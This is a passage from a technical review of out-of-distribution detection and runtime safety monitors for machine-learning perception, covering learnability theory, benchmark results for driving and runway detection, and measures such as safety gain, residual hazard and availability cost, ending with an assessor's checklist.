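Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the problem as follows. All training images come from one distribution, D_in. In operation, a share α of the images comes from another distribution, D_out, so the detector receives a mixture:

D = (1 − α) · D_in + α · D_out

The developers know neither α nor D_out. In the simplest case, the detector's risk is its error rate on the mixture:

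risk = (1 − α) · (share of familiar images rejected) + α · (share of foreign images accepted)

OOD detection is "learnable" for a collection of distribution pairs if a single training algorithm approaches the lowest achievable risk for every pair as the training set grows. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is not learnable without assumptions about the distributions. Ordinary classification can be, because its training and test images come from the same distribution.

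The reason is easiest to see when the distributions of familiar and foreign images overlap, so that some images could come from either. In rain, a distant blur may be a cyclist, who is inside the shuttle's ODD, or a horse rider, who is outside it. Suppose 10% of familiar images and 50% of foreign ones show such a blur. If 1% of all images are foreign, then 9.9% of all images are familiar blurs and 0.5% are foreign blurs, so the detector should accept blurs. If half of all images are foreign, then 5% are familiar blurs and 25% are foreign blurs, so it should reject them. The training images are the same in both cases, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing the right rule.

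Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, even though it does not depend on α. The result holds because the best ranking of images depends on which foreign images appear.

Even without the overlap, detection is learnable for fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets this condition because it can produce only finitely many images, but the guarantee then comes from learning about each image separately. If all permitted images were equally likely, a detector that accepted only images from its training set would need about 4.6 training images for every permitted image to accept 99% of the permitted images.

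*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that even an algorithm that could learn any rule would fail, however many training examples it used, so the limits of neural networks are not the cause. In the proof, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and only one of them is foreign. After training on a million familiar numbers, the algorithm still cannot tell which of the remaining numbers is the foreign one. If it accepts numbers it has never received, it accepts the foreign one too, and if it rejects them, it rejects nearly every familiar number. When 10% of inputs in operation are foreign, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error rate below 9%, compared with 10% for accepting every input.

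### Conditions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri then add assumptions until detection becomes learnable. In each case below, familiar and foreign inputs do not overlap.

| Added condition | What the detector accepts |
|---|---|
| A known minimum distance τ separates familiar from foreign inputs | Everything within τ of a training example |
| The density of familiar inputs changes smoothly, so it fades to zero before the foreign inputs begin | Regions where training examples are dense enough |
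| The density of foreign inputs changes smoothly, so few of them lie close to familiar ones | Everything within a small distance of a training example |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and do not concentrate on its edge | Everything between training examples |

The minimum distance gives the simplest guarantee. The detector never accepts a foreign input, because none lies within τ of a training example, and it rejects fewer familiar inputs as the training set grows. If developers also know a limit on the size of the familiar region, they can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. The same is true of the two smoothness conditions, but not of the convex region.

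The number of examples needed may be impractically large. If a network represents each image with 768 features, covering a ball of radius 2τ with balls of radius τ takes at least 2^768 of them. Real images occupy only a small part of that space, so a detector may need far fewer, but developers would have to know how small that part is.

### Whether an ODD boundary leaves a gap

The shuttle's ODD excludes visibility below 200 metres. Fog with a visibility of 201 metres looks almost exactly like fog with a visibility of 199 metres, so no gap separates permitted images from forbidden ones.

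The smoothness conditions fail too. If both kinds of fog are about equally common on the campus, the limit falls within a common condition, and the density of permitted images drops abruptly to zero there. Developers who follow boundary testing practice and collect extra images just inside the limit make the drop steeper.

Some ODDs with numerical inputs are convex. The take-off model's ranges for speed and altitude form a rectangle, and any point between two points in the rectangle is also in it. Conditional rules can break convexity. The shuttle may drive at 20 km/h in rain of 2 mm/h and at 12 km/h in rain of 4 mm/h, but not at 16 km/h in rain of 3 mm/h, which is halfway between them. Sets of camera images are further from convex, since averaging the pixels of two street photographs produces a double exposure.

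Some inputs that the shuttle's ODD excludes, such as a horse rider close to the camera, look quite unlike anything it includes. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when out-of-distribution images clearly differ from in-distribution ones in both content and style, but they advise against expecting one algorithm to work in every situation.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, measured the effect of gradually changing conditions. They fitted a density model to the features a network extracted from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs without bad weather. They then tested it on copies of the photographs with three levels of synthetic fog, corresponding to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. The last column gives the accuracy of one of the networks they used to label every pixel,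 measured as the average overlap between its regions and the correct ones.

| Visibility | Foggy images accepted (FPR@95) | AUROC | Labelling accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 84% | 68% | 76% |
| 300 m | 45% | 87% | 74% |
| 150 m | 7% | 98.5% | 68% |

The shuttle's limit of 200 metres lies between the last two rows. With the threshold used here, the detector would reject 55% of images at 300 metres, which is inside the ODD, and accept 7% at 150 metres, which is outside it. The developers could reduce the false alarms by adding images of fog inside the ODD to the training set. But images of fog outside the ODD would then be closer to the training data, and the detector would probably accept more of them.

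Schmidt and colleagues reply that light fog is inherently hard to detect and does the network little harm. Their own further test partly contradicts this. They added the same fog to Lost and Found, a set of photographs of small obstacles on roads. At the lightest level, the density model accepted 92% of the foggy images. Yet with one of the two obstacle-finding networks set to find 95% of obstacle pixels, this fog raised the share of ordinary pixels it wrongly flagged from 26% to 45%. The other network was hardly affected. At the thickest level, the density model accepted 48% of images, compared with 7% on Cityscapes.

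The developers can check a limit such as 200 metres of visibility better with a visibility sensor and a safety margin than with an OOD detector. They need the detector for conditions that no sensor measures, and whether it works there depends on what its score responds to.

### Scores that measure something else

Li and colleagues argue that the usual detectors measure the wrong properties to establish whether an image came from a different distribution. Feature-based scores measure whether the image has unusual features inside the network, and output-based scores measure whether the network's prediction among the known classes is uncertain.

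In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. But when the Mahalanobis score was used to detect images of dogs, its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the features of the two almost entirely overlapped. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, was about as confident that dogs were trucks as it was about real trucks. For the same reason, a network trained on pedestrians, cyclists and cars could classify a horse rider as a cyclist.

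A network's output can also be uncertain for in-distribution images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the dataset's 1,000 classes, so more than one label is correct. When Li and colleagues used output-based scores to distinguish these photographs from out-of-distribution ones, the scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

They also tested 14 networks trained or adapted for ImageNet on three sets of foreign images. At the usual 95% setting, detectors using the maximum softmax probability accepted 66.5% of foreign images on average. Detectors using three other output-based scores, including the energy score, also accepted more than 60% on average.

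Li and colleagues estimated how much a better score could help by training a linear classifier to tell familiar images from foreign ones, using the images' features and the correct labels. A real detector has no such labels, so this "oracle" estimates the best result that any feature-based score could achieve. Even with the largest network, a version of DINOv2 trained on images from across the internet, the oracle's AUROC was below 95% on foreign objects similar to the known classes. They call this error irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

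Existing scores fall well short of the oracle, mostly because they include features that are irrelevant to the difference between in-distribution and foreign images. When Li and colleagues used the foreign images to select the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose by more than ten points on average. But a selection that helped with one set of foreign images made detection worse on others, so developers cannot select the right combinations in advance for unknown images.

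### Training on foreign examples

Developers can train the network to give low-confidence predictions on images that belong to none of its classes, a method called outlier exposure. Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Detection improved on most test sets of new kinds of objects, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

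The method also reduced accuracy by more than 10%, compared with ordinary training, on images that showed familiar objects but differed in style or quality. The network should still have recognised these images. With this method, the shuttle could be more likely to reject a horse rider but less likely to recognise a pedestrian in a slightly blurred image.

Adding a class for "anything else" has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Developers would need examples of the extra class that resemble whatever the shuttle will meet.

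Another approach uses several networks, or a range of plausible settings for one network, and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Adding more training data of the familiar kind makes the plausible settings more alike, so they may also agree about unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues added training data in a test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse.

Out-of-distribution detection also conflicts with the network's main task. Developers want a pedestrian detector to work equally well on dry and wet roads, so they train it to ignore the difference. The better they succeed, the less information the network's features contain about whether the road is wet.

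### Why a better density model can detect worse

A generative model that estimates how probable each image is seems to avoid these problems, since it does not depend on known classes. But a low probability under the familiar distribution is not enough to establish that an image is foreign. That depends on the ratio

p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of familiar images supplies only the lower half.

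Li and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A developer who knows only the familiar inputs fits a bell curve with the same standard deviation and some centre μ, and uses its density as the score.

The best fit is μ = 0. Under this model, −2 and 2 are equally likely, so the detector gives them the same score, although −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 is more likely foreign. The AUROC is 0.855. If the developer instead moves μ far to the left, the model fits the familiar numbers very poorly, but it always rates smaller numbers as more familiar than larger ones. This ranking is ideal here because the foreign numbers tend to be larger, and the AUROC rises to 0.921. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar numbers,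 the detector accepts 48% of foreign numbers with the accurate model and 36% with the poor one.

The bad model benefits from where the foreign numbers happen to be. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the accurate model's would still be 0.855. A developer without foreign examples therefore has no reason to prefer the bad model, but cannot assume that improving the fit will improve detection.

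The same thing happens with images. Li and colleagues modelled the features of ImageNet photographs with one bell-shaped cloud per class, as the Mahalanobis score does. As they gradually replaced the fitted shape of the clouds with plain spheres, the model described familiar images less well but detected unfamiliar ones better. A Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet, detected unfamiliar plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. It could often rebuild textures accurately without having trained on them, so its reconstruction error was often too low to flag them as unfamiliar.

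Probability also depends on how finely the model divides the familiar images. In another of their examples, the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will typically rate any dog as 100 times less probable than any cat, even if the developers only want to detect animals that are neither.

Some detectors instead test whether an image is typical, meaning that it lies in a region that contains most familiar images. Consider random noise made of 150,528 numbers, as many as in a small colour image, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable image is all zeros, but nearly all samples lie about 388 units away from it. The all-zero image is therefore highly untypical in its distance from zero, but typical in its average value, which is close to 0 for nearly all samples. Developers have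 to choose which property to test, and the right choice depends on the foreign images.

Detectors that reduce an image to one number have a related limit. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann et al., 2026) extends an earlier proof that, for nearly any such score, some foreign distribution produces the same spread of scores as the familiar one. A threshold that rejects 5% of familiar images then also rejects only 5% of these foreign ones. For example, if a detector gives horse riders the same spread of scores as cyclists, replacing every cyclist with a horse rider will not change how often it raises an alarm. The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not how often a shuttle would meet one.

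### Foreign images chosen for benchmarks

A detector's published score depends heavily on which out-of-distribution images the researchers chose. In Li and colleagues' tests, a detector that used the largest logit of a medium-sized network wrongly accepted 40% of close-up textures, 66% of photographs of unfamiliar plants and animals, and 79% of photographs of objects similar to the known classes. A developer who tested this detector only on textures would greatly overestimate how well it handles the other two kinds of image.

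The supposedly foreign images may also have been in the network's training data. The hardest of these sets comes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that some developers use for pretraining. Networks pretrained on it were much better at detection than other networks, though their ordinary accuracy was almost the same.

Driving benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection mostly test whether a detector can find unusual objects. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses five established benchmarks, three focused on things such as animals and unusual vehicles and two on small obstacles such as boxes and debris. Its method also trains on objects, which are cut out of other photographs and pasted into street scenes. Good results on these benchmarks are evidence that a detector can flag a horse rider or a fallen box, but little evidence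 that it can flag glare or a smeared lens.

Real images of bad weather are scarce. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving has only 101 real photographs, and that Foggy Cityscapes adds simulated fog to clear photographs. Even if a detector rejected all 101 real images, and the images were independent tests, the 3/n rule would only bound its miss rate at about 3%. For lidar, the review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) found relatively little research and no dedicated benchmark.

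When researchers use real weather, the out-of-distribution images often come from a different camera and different streets. The density model of Schmidt and colleagues accepted only 0.3% of images from ACDC, a set of real photographs in fog, rain, snow and darkness. But it also accepted only 0.6% of images from A2D2, another driving dataset, which the researchers included as a minor change of domain. The detector may have rejected both sets because of the camera or the place. A shuttle developer who relied on the ACDC result could expect near-perfect weather detection and get something closer to the results for synthetic fog on matching scenes.

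Averaging the network's uncertainty over all pixels did much worse. One network was usually more certain about images from India than about the familiar ones, which gave an AUROC of 9.5%.

Schmidt and colleagues also simulated a failed part of the camera by placing white boxes over the image. The density model did not reliably detect boxes smaller than about 0.7% of the image area. In an image of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, a square of that size is 121 pixels high. If the camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels, the square could hide an adult 28 metres away.

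*LARD 2.0* (2026), a successor to the runway dataset LARD, is a more suitable source of difficult images for developers of landing systems. It includes an "Extended ODD" group of runways close to the ODD boundary, and its experiments compare runway detectors trained with and without these examples. Developers could also use the group to test whether an OOD detector flags an aircraft that is just outside its ODD.

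### Large pretrained models

Defenders of OOD detection argue that much of the evidence against it comes from networks that learned too little. A network trained on millions of varied images may distinguish dogs from cats even if the system's own classifier does not.

Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested this on road scenes. They extracted image features with four large pretrained networks, including CLIP and DINOv2, and modelled the density of the training images' features. This method detected unusual objects, changed conditions and combinations of both better than established detectors did. When they rejected the images with the lowest density scores, a separate network labelled the remaining scenes more accurately.

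In some of their tests, they compared Cityscapes images with foggy versions of Cityscapes and with obstacles recorded in similar conditions, so a different camera or city is a less likely explanation for those results.

This is good evidence for using pretrained networks, and Li and colleagues agree that pretraining generally improves detection. But in Li's tests, the overlap between familiar and foreign features shrank only slowly as networks grew, and the best existing score remained well below the oracle even for the largest network. Keser and colleagues' density model needs no foreign images, but they chose their thresholds using a few familiar and foreign samples. A shuttle developer who followed their procedure would therefore have to guess which foreign images to use.

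### Detectors for specified kinds of damage

Developers can make the task easier by naming the changes they want to detect. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) built a system that detects damaged images, such as blurred, noisy or heavily compressed ones. They attached a small network to an object detector and trained the network to group images by the kind of damage instead of by what they show. An image's score is how far the network places it from the average undamaged image. Because this network runs alongside the object detector, it can be sensitive to blur while the object detector learns to ignore blur.

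The table compares its AUROC with those of general methods on everyday photographs with several kinds of artificial damage. The test damage was similar, but not identical, to the damage used in training.

| Detector | Mildest damage | Most severe damage |
|---|---|---|
| Density model of features from all layers | 50% | 73% |
| Mahalanobis | 63% | 75% |
| Nearest neighbours | 66% | 79% |
| GRAM | 64% | 86% |
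| Detector built for image damage | 89% | 97% |

The specialised detector's advantage is greatest for mild damage, where the density model does no better than chance. The specialised detector also worked on five driving and drone datasets without further training, with an AUROC of at least 83% for mild damage and 97% for severe damage.

Real weather was harder to detect. On road images with heavy snow, heavy rain or dense fog, the AUROC ranged from 64% to 91%, and from 72% to 97% after the researchers added synthetic weather to the training. They kept only weather with strong visible effects, and left out light weather in one dataset because the boundary between normal and abnormal was ambiguous. The omitted images are the most similar to conditions near an ODD limit.

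For the campus shuttle, such a detector is a sensible way to catch a smeared lens. The developers can photograph the route through dirty lenses and measure how often the detector reacts. A sharp, well-lit image of a horse rider should not trigger it, and Becker and colleagues do not design it for new kinds of objects. They also warn that a change of camera may require a new threshold. A set of specialised detectors covers only the problems developers have listed, so it has the same weakness as the ODD's list of attributes.

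### One layer among several

Dario and colleagues combine an OOD detector with an ODD monitor and a monitor of the model scope, and use the OOD detector only for images inside the ODD but unlike the training data. The shuttle's ODD monitor already checks visibility, position and light, so the OOD detector does not need to find those boundaries in the image.

Fang and colleagues' theory supports dividing the work this way. They prove that if the number of possible familiar distributions is finite, detection is learnable exactly when each one has a detector that is nearly the best possible both on the familiar images and on every foreign distribution that might accompany them. If a visibility sensor reliably removes thick fog, the OOD detector has fewer foreign distributions to handle, so a detector that suits all of them is more likely to exist.

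The remaining images may still be difficult to detect. An image of an unusual pedestrian on a permitted road has the same camera, background and light as the training images, so most of it looks like them. The shuttle should also be able to handle such an image, because it is inside the ODD. Stopping for every one would make the service less useful and wouldn't fix the gap in the training data.

Developers cannot assume that the visibility sensor and the OOD detector fail independently. Both are most likely to miss fog just beyond the permitted limit, where a small measurement error hides the violation and the image looks much like permitted fog. If they miss the same cases, using both detects no more fog violations than using one.

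A combined system also needs to choose a response. The shuttle should clean a smeared lens and brake for a horse rider, but a single OOD score may be the same for both. Jaziri and colleagues found that scores for different kinds of foreign images overlapped heavily, even when the detectors separated all of them well from familiar images. Their method records several measurements as a diffusion model removes noise from an image, and uses the pattern to identify the kind of change. Separate monitors for the shuttle's lens, the weather and unusual objects would serve the same purpose, as long as the developers know which kinds of change to separate.

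## How to measure what the monitors add to safety

Suppose the shuttle's monitors together reject 40 of every 100 camera images. Whether this makes the shuttle safer depends on how many of those 40 images the pedestrian detector would have got wrong. An engineer cannot get that number from AUROC or FPR@95, which measure how well a monitor separates foreign images from familiar ones.

### Foreign images and wrong answers

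*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches. Networks often get unfamiliar images right, and rejecting those images makes the system less available but no safer. Networks also get some familiar images wrong, and even a perfect out-of-distribution detector accepts those.

Their alternative is "out-of-model-scope" (OMS) detection. An ideal OMS monitor rejects exactly the inputs that the particular network gets wrong. Testers can therefore check whether each answer is right, without deciding which inputs count as out-of-distribution. For example, when the researchers brightened a set of photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%, but nobody can say at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution.

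To find out how much the difference matters, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector in 54 scenarios, using two types of network and three collections of small images. When the foreign images showed new kinds of objects, which the network could not classify correctly, the perfect detector still caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median case. It missed a larger share of errors when the foreign images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many of these altered images that the network classified correctly.

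These figures depend on what share of the test images is foreign. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on all foreign ones. If half of all images are foreign, a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of the errors. If only 1% are foreign, which is more realistic for a campus shuttle, the detector catches 17%, because most errors occur on familiar images.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, which ranked differently at finding foreign images than at finding errors. Zimmermann and colleagues report a similar difference for their person detector. Three OOD detectors raised the share of people found in accepted images from 64.3% to only about 65%, while a monitor trained on the person detector's failures raised it to 84.5%. On sketches, however, two of the three OOD detectors did better than that monitor, so unfamiliarity can be a useful warning when images change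 drastically.

Testing for errors is also limited, because a labelled test set contains only the situations that developers have collected. If the set has no images of horse riders, the shuttle's developers cannot use it to test how the monitor responds to them. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend adding foreign images to the test set while still scoring the monitor on how well it detects the network's errors.

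### Three measures

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for comparing monitors. In the simplest version, each is a share of all test images:

- **Safety gain** is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects.
- **Residual hazard** is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts.
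- **Availability cost** is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects.

Safety gain plus residual hazard equals the network's error rate without a monitor, and safety gain plus availability cost equals the share of images the monitor rejects.

Suppose the shuttle's detector gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and a monitor rejects 200 images, including 60 of the errors. The safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard 0.04 and the availability cost 0.14. A monitor that rejected 200 images at random would catch about 20 errors, which would still lower the residual hazard from 0.10 to 0.08.

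Engineers can expose such a monitor by calculating the error rate among accepted images:

error rate among accepted images = residual hazard / (1 − safety gain − availability cost)

The error rate on accepted images is 5% with the skilled monitor and 10% with the random one, which is the same as without a monitor. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call this rate "selective risk" and the residual hazard "generalized risk". They recommend generalized risk for comparing methods across all thresholds, and consider selective risk useful for a system with a fixed threshold. The shuttle has a fixed threshold and acts only on the images its monitor accepts.

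### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used these measures to test an ODD monitor, an OOD detector and an OMS monitor on vision-based landing. They trained and validated a small network that draws a box around the runway, using only the 64% of training images (7,868 of 12,212) that were inside the stated landing ODD. Those images showed 27 runways.

The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the landing cone. The OOD detector checks the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. The OMS monitor examines the values in the network's last layer for each box the network draws. It rejects a detection whose values fall outside the ranges stored from correct detections in the training images.

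The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and the network got 20.2% of the images wrong. The table's columns for rejected images and both error rates are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate among rejected | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | – | 20.2% |
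| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 27% | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the residual hazard falls from 0.202 to 0.105. Most of this reduction comes from rejecting 40.8% of the images, since rejecting the same share at random would leave a residual hazard of about 0.120. The monitors catch about 215 errors, only about 32 more than random rejection would, and they reject 39% of the images that the network gets right. The network is still wrong on 17.7% of the images that pass all three monitors.

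The ODD monitor rejects about 453 images, and the network makes errors on about 102 of them (about 22%), which is close to the 20.2% error rate for the whole test set. A random selection of that size would usually contain between 77 and 106 errors, so this result could be due to chance. The network works almost as well outside the landing cone as inside it. The ODD monitor is therefore a poor way to find errors on these images, but it is still useful because it keeps the aircraft in conditions for which the developers have evidence.

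The OMS monitor is clearly better than chance, since 38% of the images it rejects are errors. Adding the OOD detector to the other two monitors rejects another 13.1% of all images, but only 17.6% of these are errors, the same rate as among the images the other two had accepted. These extra rejections therefore reduce availability without making an accepted answer any more reliable.

Dario and colleagues interpret the results more favourably. They consider the combined safety gain of 0.097 close enough to the sum of the separate gains, 0.127, to show that the monitors complement one another. But three independent random monitors with the same rejection rates would give an even closer match, with a combined gain of about 0.086 and separate gains adding up to about 0.101.

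### Noise, fog and frosted glass

The researchers then damaged the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. They left the aircraft's recorded position unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage. The table shows some of the results for the OOD detector alone. The shares of rejected images and the last column are again calculated from the published figures.

| Damage | Error rate without monitor | Images rejected | Availability cost | Residual hazard | Error rate among accepted |
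|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.679 | 0.000 | Too few images |
| Heaviest fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 0.666 | 0.012 | About 23% |
| Mildest fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 0.311 | 0.153 | 25.5% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 0.134 | 0.327 | 40.6% |

Under the mildest Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value slightly at random, the detector rejects all but about four of the 2,212 images. The rejected images include every error, but also nearly all the images that the network gets right.

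Medium frosted blur is more dangerous because the detector misses most of the errors. Answers on accepted images are wrong slightly more often than answers overall, so the detector does worse than random rejection. It leaves a residual hazard of 0.327, compared with about 0.311 for random rejection. Adding the OMS monitor lowers the residual hazard to 0.275, but only by rejecting more images, and about 41% of the accepted answers are still wrong.

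The OMS monitor also fails under the strongest noise. The network gets 81.6% of these images wrong, and the monitor catches errors on only 4.7%. The monitor examines the boxes the network draws, so it may have had nothing to examine when the network missed the runway altogether. Dario and colleagues conclude that an OOD detector should remove damaged images before the OMS monitor examines the rest.

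They also accept a high rejection rate for such damage because it is rare. This is reasonable if the damage lasts a few seconds. But if a failing camera adds noise to every image, the crew loses the landing aid for the whole approach and must be able to land without it.

### How far the runway results apply

Dario and colleagues chose the smallest version of YOLOv5, a fast object detector, because an aircraft needs answers in real time. They trained it on images of only 22 runways. A larger network with more varied training data would probably make fewer errors, and might make different kinds of errors.

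The accuracy criterion was also strict. The researchers counted a box as correct only if its overlap with the true box was at least 70% of the area the two boxes cover together, while many studies require 50%. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a fifth of its width has an overlap of 67%, so it fails the 70% test but passes the 50% test. The stricter test is reasonable because a later stage looks for the runway's corners inside the box, and the shifted box cuts some of them off. But an assessor cannot assume that every error in the study is dangerous.

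All the images were synthetic. The test dataset includes real footage, but the researchers left it out because they had trained the network only on synthetic images. The 2,212 images show only 79 runways, about 28 images each, so they are far from 2,212 independent tests.

Finally, the monitors were deliberately simple, so more sophisticated ones might perform better. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts an integrity check from satellite navigation to measure how well a network's predicted runway points fit together. Its tests imitated a wrong prediction by shifting some of the points by 184 metres. The check can expose errors that make the runway's shape inconsistent, but tests with artificial errors don't show how many real errors it would catch.

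Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for a safety-critical system. The effect of the rejections in flight depends on when they occur. If they are spread evenly over an approach, the aircraft still receives about six usable images out of ten, but if they occur together, it may have no guidance for the last kilometre.

### From wrong answers to accidents

A monitor can do well on single images and badly in a moving vehicle. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. Their monitor stopped the car when the image contrast was too low or when the detected boxes changed implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran 53 simulations, most with damaged images, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

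| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured by the first method, the monitor catches three quarters of the errors with few false alarms. Measured by the second, it prevents only about four of the eight collisions and cuts driving time by 80%. The simulated car did not start again after braking, so a single false alarm ended the trip. At a rate of 0.065, independent false alarms would occur about every 15 frames, and each simulation lasted 220 frames.

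The safety gain can be negative. In the same paper, a monitor for emergency drone landings sometimes rejected a good site and left the drone with a worse one.

Most errors are also harmless. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) examines a car detector on images inside a stated ODD. The detector missed something in at least 40% of the images, but missed a vehicle in the critical area ahead in only about 0.5%. One monitor, a neural network, caught most of these dangerous misses but also needlessly rejected 77% of the images. Another, based on readable rules, needlessly rejected only 3% but caught none of the dangerous misses. There were only about a dozen dangerous images, too few to rank the monitors reliably.

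A monitor's value can also change when developers improve the component it monitors. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) trained a simulated driver in stages and paired each version with the same emergency-braking monitor. The table compares two versions in heavy traffic.

| | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
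| Share of crashes prevented by monitor | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The later version drives more safely on its own, but the complete vehicle crashes 18% more often. Training removed many of the mistakes the monitor could correct and left more mistakes that it could not correct. These simulated drivers were far worse than any real product, so the numbers do not apply to real cars, but they show that developers cannot measure a monitor once and apply the result to every later version of the network.

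### A checklist for an assessor

1. **Define an error.** The developers should state what counts as a wrong answer and explain which wrong answers could cause harm.
2. **Ask for all three measures and the error rate among accepted images.** Safety gain and residual hazard must add up to the error rate without a monitor. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, the sum varies from about 0.40 to 0.48 between monitors for the same detector, so those figures need an explanation.
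3. **Compare the monitor with random rejection.** The random monitor should reject the same share of images.
4. **Remove one monitor at a time.** If the error rate among accepted images stays the same, the developers need another reason to keep that monitor, such as enforcing the ODD.
5. **Separate the conditions.** Results for clear images, fog, blur and foreign objects should appear separately, together with how often the developers expect each condition in operation.
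6. **Count independent cases.** Twenty-eight pictures of one runway are not 28 independent tests. The developers should also have chosen the thresholds on different images from those in the test.
7. **Test the whole system, including its response to an alarm.** *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes simulations that repeat the same scenarios with and without the monitor. The assessor should check that they include harm from false alarms, such as a collision from behind after unnecessary braking.
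8. **Repeat the measurements after every change to the network.** The tests should cover the new network and its monitor together, even if the monitor has not changed.
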